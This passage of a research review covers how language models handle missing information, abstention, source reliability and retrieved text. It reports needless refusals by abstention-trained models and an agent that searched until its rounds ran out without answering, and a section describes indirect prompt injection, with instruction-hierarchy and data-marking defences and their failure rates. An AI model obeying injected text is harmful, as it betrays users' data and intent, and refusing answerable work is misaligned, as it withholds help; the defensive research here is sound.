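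These models are from early 2025 or before, but more recent work finds the same asymmetry in a harder setting, where the model has no intact copy to compare against. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as checkers that read the transcript of a medical consultation and an AI-written note, then flag problems. According to the companion study, *One note in three* (2026), the checkers scored 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50–0.63 for missing content, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Physicians in an earlier study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

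It helped to list the facts that the note should contain and then check for each one, which replaces a search for a gap with searches for specific facts. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so both versions still missed most of the notes with an omission.

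Current models also often fail to notice when part of an object is missing from a picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of the object in each of 452 images and asked whether the part was visible. GPT-6 Luna correctly answered "no" for 42.7% of the images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 54.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 70.1%. People did so for 97.6%.

### Answering from partial evidence

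Search agents often have to decide whether to answer when they have found only some of the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) gave four open-weight models three kinds of passages for difficult research questions they had answered wrongly from memory. Neutral passages were on the topic but did not contain the answer. Partial passages came from documents with some of the relevant evidence, but also did not contain the answer. Complete passages included the answer. The models could not search for more. The table shows how often they abstained, in percent.

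| Model | Neutral | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8 | 42.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.8 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9 | 21.2 | 2.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Nemotron answered about 99% of the time, whatever text it received. The other three models clearly distinguished complete evidence from partial evidence and neutral text, though they answered more often with partial evidence than with neutral text. Some partial passages may have allowed a model to infer the answer, so these replies were not necessarily all guesses. Neutral text was rarely enough to answer correctly. In a smaller test with nine of the questions, only one of 180 replies based on neutral excerpts was right.

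These rates partly reflect pressure from the conversation, because three-quarters of the prompts also contained the model's own earlier wrong answer. When an earlier assistant turn stated that answer confidently, Gemma's abstention rate with neutral passages fell by 31.9 points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, gpt-oss's abstention rate was 41.3 points higher than without any earlier answer. Part of this rise may be due to the wording of the user's request, since a reply that the model could not confirm the claim counted as an abstention. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

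### Why guessing pays

Training may teach models to answer even when information is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. Across 20 models, larger ones were hardly better at declining to answer.

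Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from, to isolate the effect of reasoning. When they should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science, where the extra training had made them more accurate. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further but did not improve abstention, and made abstention worse on one dataset. While reasoning, the models often expressed doubt, but then invented the missing detail and gave a firm answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but do not state this.

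Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the reward is to blame. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for anything else. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and an abstention earns zero, then a model whose best guess is right with probability $p$ gains on average by answering when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

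If wrong answers carry no penalty, $c$ is zero and any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing is better than abstaining only when $p$, the chance of being right, is above 50%. If it loses three points, $p$ must be above 75%. To follow such a rule, a model also needs a reliable estimate of $p$.

Two training experiments support this account. The developers of Tülu, an open family of models, published a checkpoint after each stage of training, and abstention got worse after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Abstention on questions with missing details had already dropped sharply when the model learned to imitate example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues think those examples rarely included incomplete questions. Joren and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Mistral-7B on 2,000 questions with their answers.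 On one benchmark, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to zero, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 68.6%. Replacing a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know" restored abstention only to about 2%.

The evidence on reasoning itself is less settled. Kirichenko and colleagues included only two models in their comparison, and they got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. Thakur and colleagues switched thinking on and off in 13 models. Without retrieval, thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in eight models and raised it in none, but this finding changes if responses that deny the question's premise count as abstentions. With retrieval, the effect varied by model.

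In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models better at abstaining, without causing many more needless refusals. Some of the failure is therefore default behavior that instructions can change.

### Refusing when the answer is there

A model can score perfectly on unanswerable questions by never answering anything. Thakur and colleagues tested three models trained to abstain, and all three abstained too often on answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the training, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The search had found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so most of its refusals to answer them were needless.

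A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model can tell the two kinds of question apart. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) with 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. They asked every question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong one in its place. The table gives results in percent for six of the eight models. The last column is an approximation derived from the study's published rates.

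| Model | Abstained: right answer offered | Abstained: right answer removed | Correct, when it answered and could be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 59 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 58 |

Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 points on average across the eight models, while the models' usual abstention rates differed by as much as 63 points. Each model seems to have its own general tendency to answer, which depends only slightly on whether a right answer is available.

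Wilcox and colleagues are too harsh in calling the abstentions in the first column false. The models had no source text and had to answer from what they had learned in training, so a model that didn't know the answer was right to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained most and was also by far the most accurate when it did answer, which suggests that it abstained mainly when it was unsure. But when the right answer was not among the options, it still chose a wrong one 25.9% of the time. No Arctic expert checked the questions, and some of the options marked wrong may be defensible.

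Which of these models looks better depends on the scoring rule. When the right answer was available, Sol gave it about 58% of the time and Astra about 34%, so a test that counts only right answers favours Sol. If the test also deducts a point for each wrong answer, Astra scores about 31 points per 100 questions and Sol about 15.

### Ask, search, qualify or decline?

What a model should do about missing information depends on where that information can be found. Only the user knows the dog's weight, so the model should ask. The definition of "Trademarks" is elsewhere in the contract, so the model should search the contract before answering. If it can't see the rest of the contract, it can answer with a caveat, such as that the duty covers similar names unless the contract defines the term more narrowly. If neither the user nor any available source can supply the fact, and a wrong answer would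 be harmful, the model should decline to answer and say what is missing.

Further searching also needs a limit. Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron the decisive passage at the start of 51 runs and let it search. In 19 of those runs, it kept searching until it had used all 20 rounds, then returned no answer.

Sometimes a model has several true statements but lacks the information to tell which one applies now. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark built from 541 conflicts in an assistant's memories of a user that can't be resolved from those memories alone. In some, the right choice depends on a circumstance that the request leaves out. For example, the best way to reach a colleague may change with their work situation. In others, the user keeps adopting and dropping a habit, or two sources disagree, such as a written policy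 and a verbal exception to it.

Since these cases have no single right answer, two language models graded the replies from 0 to 4 on five skills: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. None of the five models tested reached 15 points out of 20, even with all the relevant memories in the prompt. Asking for missing information was the weakest skill for every model. Cases about changing habits were the hardest, averaging about 10 or 11 points. In these cases, the models recounted the history accurately (about 3.5 out of 4) but scored only about 0.7 for asking, and they often recommended a fixed routine as if the latest habit would last.

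The low scores for asking may overstate the problem, because the graders score every reply on whether it asks. A reply that gives separate advice for each circumstance could serve the user just as well, but would still lose points for not asking a question.

Yang and colleagues found that simple rules, such as trusting the latest memory or the majority, always pick one side of a conflict that the evidence leaves open. Always asking the user delays help that the model could already give. They instead had the model write down what was uncertain and then choose one of six actions: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask the user, verify with a source, defer the decision, or suggest a trial that the user could easily reverse. The model had to take the least cautious action that the evidence justified, and be more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

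This improved how well the actions of Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o matched the evidence. Sonnet and GPT-4o also got better at asking for or covering what the decision depended on, but Gemini got worse at this, so its overall score barely changed.

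## How do models treat information from untrusted sources?

A message can be recent and relevant but come from someone the model has no reason to believe. Suppose someone at an unknown outside address emails the office assistant that the project meeting is now in Room C and asks for a list of the attendees. The assistant has to decide whether to believe the claim about the room and whether to send the list. The answers can differ, because a colleague who is always right about rooms may not be entitled to the list, and a manager may be entitled to it but wrong about the room.

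### How much should advice count?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for belief. Suppose a question has four options, and a source that is right with probability $r$ recommends option X. If X is correct, the source names it with probability $r$. If another option Y is correct, the source names X with probability $(1-r)/3$, provided it spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. The advice should therefore multiply the odds of X against Y by

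$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At $r = 0.25$ the source does no better than a random pick, so its advice carries no information and the factor is 1. At $r = 0.9$ the factor is 27. Below 0.25 the advice counts against X, and a source that is always wrong rules X out.

For example, a model might give answer Y a 70% chance and each of three other answers, including X, 10%. If a source that is right half the time recommends X, the odds of X against Y triple, but Y still leads by 58% to 25%. If the source is right 90% of the time, X rises to 75%. A model that reasons perfectly will therefore sometimes give up a correct answer when a reliable source is wrong.

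### Advice from a dog

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared small reasoning models with this standard. The researchers added a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions and ran each question hundreds of times with and without it. On average, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of X by about 11 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 8 for Gemma 4 E2B. Bayes' rule would justify increases this large if the dog were right 73–79% of the time. A professor's opinion multiplied the odds by about 47 and 31, respectively.

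The researchers then replaced the dog with a predictor whose accuracy was stated and whose errors were spread evenly, as the formula assumes. The table shows the factor by which the advice multiplied the odds of X, converted from the study's average shifts in log-odds.

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
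| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |
| 100% | no limit | 8.2 | 81.9 |

Gemma's choices hardly changed with the predictor's stated accuracy. Qwen's changed more and came close to the standard when the stated accuracy was 95%, but Qwen gave far too much weight to poor predictors. Even when the prompt described the predictor as always wrong, Gemma chose the predictor's option 73% of the time and Qwen 79%, compared with 49% for both without advice.

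Both models could move away from an option when the text ruled it out directly. When a professor thought the answer was "not (X)", the odds of X fell sharply. But the models failed to infer that advice from a very inaccurate source is evidence against the option it recommends. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still multiplied the odds of the suggested option by about 1.6. In its written reasoning, Qwen once described such a hint as "an instruction to me", which suggests that it followed the hint as an order instead of weighing it as a claim.

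Warnings helped only partly. When the hint appeared in a retrieved web page and the prompt included a warning not to rely on it, the odds of X still rose by a factor of 2.7 to 7.8. Training may be one cause. In a simulation, rewarding a tiny model for following hints made it follow a source that supplied no information. But the experiment doesn't show that Qwen or Gemma learned the habit this way, and results from models with 2 to 4 billion weights may not apply to larger ones.

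### Stated reliability in larger models

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested larger models on 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The prompt attributed a wrong option to a source that is "correct N% of the time". The table shows how often, in percent, each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the advice.

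| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Claude and Gemma distinguished reliable sources from unreliable ones. Qwen gave up about a quarter of its correct answers regardless of the source's stated reliability, and GPT-5.4 rarely gave up any.

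GPT-5.4 looks best in this table, but the test can't show that its behavior was right, because the advice was always wrong and any reliance on it counted as an error. GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly without advice, so its confidence in many answers was probably low. If so, it should have switched more often to the answer given by a source that is right 90% of the time. With $K$ options, the factor becomes $(K-1)r/(1-r)$, which for a source that is right 20% of the time is 0.75 with four options but 2.25 with ten. The number of options varied across questions, so even the 20% source sometimes deserved a little weight.

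An expert's choice swayed the models more than a majority's. They switched to a wrong option in 41.1% of cases when told that "a subject expert" had chosen it, and in 12.5% when told that "most people" had. Deferring to experts is often sensible, and accuracy rose to 84.9% when the expert chose the correct option.

Models can also work out reliability from a track record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gave six models a log of river forecasts by two villagers, one right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six rated a new forecast as more likely to be true when it came from the better forecaster, by 16 to 41 points out of 100. Five of them extended this trust to the forecaster's views on hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but barely to claims about spirits. It's reasonable to limit trust to a person's field, but accurate river forecasts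 are also weak evidence that someone understands fevers.

### Misjudging a source, or failing to use the judgement

A model that gives an unreliable website too much weight may lack the information that the site is unreliable, or may have that information and not use it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated these two failures with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. Then they told the model that a named news site gave a figure between one third and three times the true value, and asked again. Each of the 132 sites had a reliability score that combined several published ratings.

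A site's reliability made almost no difference to how much models changed their answers. The correlation was 0.06 or less for every model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This measure is somewhat imperfect because the size of a change also depends on the question. For example, a correction to a national population is a bigger number than a correction to a percentage. But even on the same question with the same kind of error, models changed their answer more for the more reliable site only 51–52% of the time. A site's popularity had slightly more influence than its reliability, though both effects were small.

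The researchers then had the models rate each site before answering again. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference scores, so the models were moderately good judges of the sites. The changes in their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the reference scores. The models therefore both misjudged sites and failed to fully apply their own ratings. The 0.46 probably exaggerates the second failure, because differences between questions would keep the correlation below 1 even if a model applied its ratings perfectly. Asking for ratings also helped the models distinguish between sites.

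Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures, but no better at telling good sites from bad ones. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them. This suggests that such models resist false figures mainly because they already have the correct answer, which doesn't help on questions where they have to rely on the source.

### Who said it, and how often

The type of source affects which information a model favors when it has no prior knowledge of the subject. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. The study measured how much the probability of each answer changed when the tables were attributed to invented sources. Eleven of the models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.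 All 13 preferred a table with a source to one without.

Repetition easily overturned these preferences. When the table from a social media user appeared twice, all the models came to favour it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When the researchers instead named a second user in the heading of a single table, the answer moved by only 6 points. This is nearly the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies, since a second copy from the same user adds no evidence, while agreement from a second user does if the two are independent.

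Telling the models that repetition should not influence them weakened the effect but often did not remove it. Training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 78% when a government agency and a social media user disagreed, and it also worked for types of source not in the training data. In this artificial setting, software could have deleted the duplicate. Real search results often repeat a claim in different words, which makes duplicates harder to find, and nobody has tested the training on reworded claims.

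Source labels can also be wrong, just as false dates made stale notes look current. It therefore helps if a memory store records where each entry came from.

### Convincing but impossible numbers

Models can also judge a source by how it presents its evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, described a sound method but sometimes reported impossible statistics. In one version, the analyst estimated 75% from a sample of 2,400 and gave a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. That interval is 0.06 points wide, but a sample of that size gives one about 3.5 points wide.

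When asked to review this claim on its own, all six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the claim in only 12–29% of cases, and even then they often sided with the analyst. In one run, the other sources suggested about 82% and the analyst 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval seemed "unrealistically precise", but still planned to estimate 52–55%.

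Not every error was a failure to apply knowledge. Spotting a flaw in a marketing example required specialist knowledge of statistics, and no model identified it more than 23% of the time, even when the flaw was presented on its own.

Presentation mattered most when no other source agreed with the analyst. When others did agree, it had little effect, partly because there was less disagreement for it to influence. Unfortunately, this means good presentation helps a false claim most when no other source supports it.

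Pradhan and Goley also tested a checklist that named the statistical errors to look for. The table shows how far the models' estimates moved toward the analyst's when no other source agreed with the analyst, on a scale from 0 (the other sources' estimate) to 1 (the analyst's). The checklist columns combine the study's baseline scores with the changes it reports.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
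|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce only blanket scepticism, but the checklist also helped the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap in trust between the two widened for all six models, and for Opus it grew from 0.01 to 0.22. The first three models also came to trust valid statistics less, so honest sources lost some trust. In practice, a developer would rarely know in advance which errors to list.

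### When retrieved text gives orders

Untrusted text can contain instructions as well as false claims, so it can lead a model to do something its user never wanted as well as to give a wrong answer. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make the model depart from what its developer or user intends. The text may reach the model indirectly, through an email, document or web page that it reads during a task. The stranger's request for the attendee list becomes a prompt injection if the assistant obeys it as though it came from the user.

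Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A language model receives both in a single stream of tokens, and a word is normally converted to the same initial vector whether it comes from the user's request or a stranger's email. Developers put markers around each part, but the model still has to learn what the markers mean and keep treating the parts differently as the text gets longer.

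Whether text counts as an instruction depends on the user's task as well as the wording. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an outside email that asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the assistant should just report the question. If the user wants the assistant to answer new emails, it should treat the question as a request for information, and refuse if company rules forbid sharing the release date. A filter that removed every request from incoming email would make the assistant useless for answering it.

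### Ranking instructions

The usual approach is to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. In the version OpenAI uses, system messages from the model's provider come first, then the application's developer, then the user, and finally the results of tools such as web searches. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it by starting with all possible replies and narrowing them down level by level. Let $S_k$ be the replies that satisfy level $k$, and $A_k$ the replies still allowed after that level. Then

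$$A_k = A_{k-1} \cap S_k$$

unless no reply is in both sets, in which case the model ignores level $k$ and $A_k = A_{k-1}$.

If the developer forbids sharing attendee lists and an email contains a request for one, the model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the email. But if neither the user nor the developer has mentioned attendee lists, the formula alone would allow the model to follow the email's request. Kariyappa and Suh therefore count any action beyond what the user or developer has authorised as a conflict. The model then has to judge what its user would have authorised, which is much harder than comparing two explicit rules.

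The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a second model kept writing new conflicting messages. A short program checked whether each reply still followed the higher-ranking instruction. Some requests were harmless but looked forbidden, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

Across 16 tests, the share of replies that followed the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people tried to make the model fail and adapted their attempts to its replies, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one in eight still failed. Its scores in science and mathematics held steady, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style also dropped.

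### Rules that fade in a long conversation

A model can know the instruction hierarchy and still fail to follow a rule. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English and later had a user ask for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came in between, and never when there were eight. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it answered almost always correctly at every length. The model could find the rule in its context even when it didn't follow it, so it was ignoring the rule in the same sense that models ignore facts.

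The researchers read the reasoning of Gemma, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to locate such failures. Sometimes the relevant rule was missing from the reasoning, which became more common for Gemma and Qwen as conversations grew longer. Sometimes both instructions appeared but the model gave priority to the wrong one, which was Qwen's main problem on safety tasks. Claude's safety failures more often came at the last step, when its reasoning reached the right decision but its reply broke the rule. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that its answer must not contain a secret code, then included the code in the answer.

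Models can recognise conflicts when asked, and a separate check can use this ability. One version looks for conflicts in the input while the model prepares its answer, so it adds little delay. Another reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary, which takes longer but can also catch a reply that contradicts the model's own reasoning. The better version reduced violations of formatting and similar rules by 81–99%, depending on the model. For GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the defence. A check that works well on a published test may therefore be much less effective against a determined attacker.

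### Marking data inside the model

Instead of teaching a model to infer which text is data, a developer can build the distinction into the model's input. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, do this by changing the vector with which each data token enters the model. They split the vector into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1)$$

The word "send" then has one starting vector in the user's request and another in an email. The rotation preserves the vector's length and its relation to other data tokens, so the model can reuse most of what it has learned about the word. The rotation adds no weights, but the model needs some further training to adapt to it.

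Zverev and colleagues applied this to six models with 7 to 13 billion weights and trained them on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they trained standard versions in which only markers and a prompt identified the data. The table gives the average success rate of indirect attacks in percent.

| Test | Markers and prompt | Rotated data |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7 | 4.9 |
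| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, attacks like those in its training set | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, other attacks | 45.0 | 36.0 |

The averages combine very different results for individual models. On the last test, the rate for Mistral 7B fell from 24% to 11%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45% to 50%. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers gave the injected text unrotated vectors and left everything else the same. The model then obeyed the injected text almost twice as often.

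The method reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, since more than a quarter of the attacks in both StruQ tests still succeeded. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges in which the software knew in advance which text was data. An agent that answers email needs a finer distinction because it has to act on some requests in the data but not others. Marking an email as data also doesn't show whether it is true, so an assistant that never sends a stranger the attendee list could still direct an employee to Room C.

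## Can confidence tell a model what to rely on?

A model can't check a document against the world, but it could weigh how sure it is of its own answer against how often such documents are right. Suppose that its answer is right with probability $m$, the document is right with probability $r$, and the two disagree. If their errors are independent and one of the two is right, the odds in favour of the document are

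$$\frac{r(1-m)}{m(1-r)}$$

Suppose a model's answer conflicts with a document that is right 90% of the time. If the model is 60% sure of its answer, it should switch, because the document has an 86% chance of being right. If it is 99% sure, it should keep its answer, because the document's chance is only 8%. If the model and the document are each right 70% of the time, they are equally likely to be right, and the system should search further or abstain. A system with accurate estimates of the model's and the document's reliability could follow the news report about PayPal and reject the claim about Poland, without a developer deciding in advance which source to trust.

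Some models can judge for themselves how far to trust a document. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better when they reasoned about this than when a fixed rule compared confidence scores. The smaller Llama-3-8B did better with the rule, although noise and bias in the scores made the rule less effective.

### Four ways to measure confidence

Token probability uses the numbers the model already computes. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) defines it as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's $n$ tokens:

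$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t)\right)$$

If the two tokens of "Room B" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.6. The score measures confidence in a particular wording, so it may be low when a model is sure of the room but could phrase the reply in many ways.

Stated confidence is a rating the model gives when asked, such as 4 out of 5. It requires no access to probabilities. Agreement across samples is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer.

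Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also uses repeated runs but counts meanings instead of wordings. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it, the method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

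Here $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all ten answers mean Room B, the entropy is 0. If seven mean Room B and three mean Room A, it is 0.61, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two groups. The measure detects arbitrary errors, which change from run to run. An assistant that has seen only Monday's invitation would say Room A every time, so its entropy would be 0.

### Scoring the measures

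A common test of calibration sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\rvert$$

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, its calibration error is 0.3. A model that reports 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 0, but its confidence can't help anyone choose between answers. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and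 how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

By these standards, small models can do very badly. In *NOVA* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B had an average calibration error of 0.538 and an AUROC of 0.587 when it answered questions from four datasets without retrieval. NOVA's remedy includes training a model to fall back on its own knowledge when retrieved passages contradict each other. This rule is meant to improve calibration, and it doesn't always lead to the better answer because, as *NOVA* acknowledges, one of the passages may be right and the model's knowledge out of date.

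For systems that may abstain, researchers measure selective answering, which covers the share of questions the system attempts and its accuracy on those. A single score can combine the two by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Under this score, a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

### Amplifying what the document changes

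Context-aware decoding changes the probability of each word as the model writes, without any training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at every step, once with the document and once without, and score each possible next token $y$ by

$$\frac{p(y \mid \text{with document})^{1+a}}{p(y \mid \text{without document})^{a}}$$

The scores are then rescaled to add up to one. With $a = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and a larger $a$ gives more weight to whatever the document made more likely.

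Suppose a correct news report raises the new answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.45 and lowers the old answer's from 0.95 to 0.55, so the old answer still leads. With $a = 1$, the new answer scores $0.45^2/0.05 = 4.05$ and the old one scores $0.55^2/0.95 = 0.32$, so the new answer's probability rises to about 0.93.

When passages contained a swapped-in name, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. With the original passages, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5 11B, a model trained to follow instructions, gained less with swapped names, rising from 73.0% to 77.1%, and its accuracy with the original passages fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

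Context-aware decoding applies the same arithmetic when the document is false. If a page claims that Lyon is the capital of France and raises the model's probability for Lyon from 0.05 to 0.45, ordinary decoding still outputs Paris, but context-aware decoding gives Lyon a probability of 0.93. That answer counts as correct on the name-swapping test, which treats the false name in the passage as the right answer.

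The method can also replace a right answer on which the model and the document agree. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.90 both with and without the document, so its score stays at 0.90. Another name in the document has a probability of 0.08 with the document and 0.001 without it, so its score is 6.4 and the method picks it instead. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports a real case. When asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered Rashida Jones under ordinary sampling. With context-aware decoding, it answered "Zooey Rice", the character's full name, which also appeared in the passage.

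### Adapting to the amount of conflict

One response is to amplify the document only when it disagrees with the model. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets $a$ at each step to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ. The highest $a$ within an answer averaged 0.45 on passages with swapped names and 0.28 on passages written to agree with the model. On the agreeing passages, fixed amplification lowered accuracy by about 24%, while AdaCAD performed about as well as ordinary decoding.

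Lee and colleagues instead separate the effect of the passage from the effect of the instruction to use it. Their method runs the model on the full prompt, on a prompt with the opposite instruction ("use your own knowledge and ignore the passage"), and on a prompt with an unrelated passage. It then amplifies the difference the instruction makes twice as strongly as the difference the passage makes. The instruction matters mainly when the passage contradicts the model's own knowledge, so amplifying its effect does little harm when the two agree. The table gives average scores for six models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights.

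| Method | Passages with a false answer | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| Separate amplification | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Separate amplification keeps most of the gain without the loss on ordinary passages, but takes about three times as long as sampling. A higher score in the first column means the models repeated the false answer more often. Lee and colleagues advise checking passages from outside sources before using the method.

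In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) try to protect answers the model already knows. For each token, their method compares the model's probabilities with and without the document. If they are similar and the model is decisive without the document, the method ignores the document. Otherwise it uses the document, and amplifies its influence only when the model is undecided even with it, which happened for 1–2% of tokens. Most of the benefit came from choosing between the runs with and without the document, rather than mixing them.

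This gate can't stop a misleading document that changes the probabilities a lot. In a check on 100 questions with hard misleading passages, Llama-3.1-8B was right 50% of the time without the passage, 29% with it and 31% with the gate.

### Letting the more confident side win

In June 2026, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, showed that these methods are versions of one formula:

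$$q(y) \propto p(y \mid \text{without document})^{1-\tau}\; p(y \mid \text{with document})^{\tau}$$

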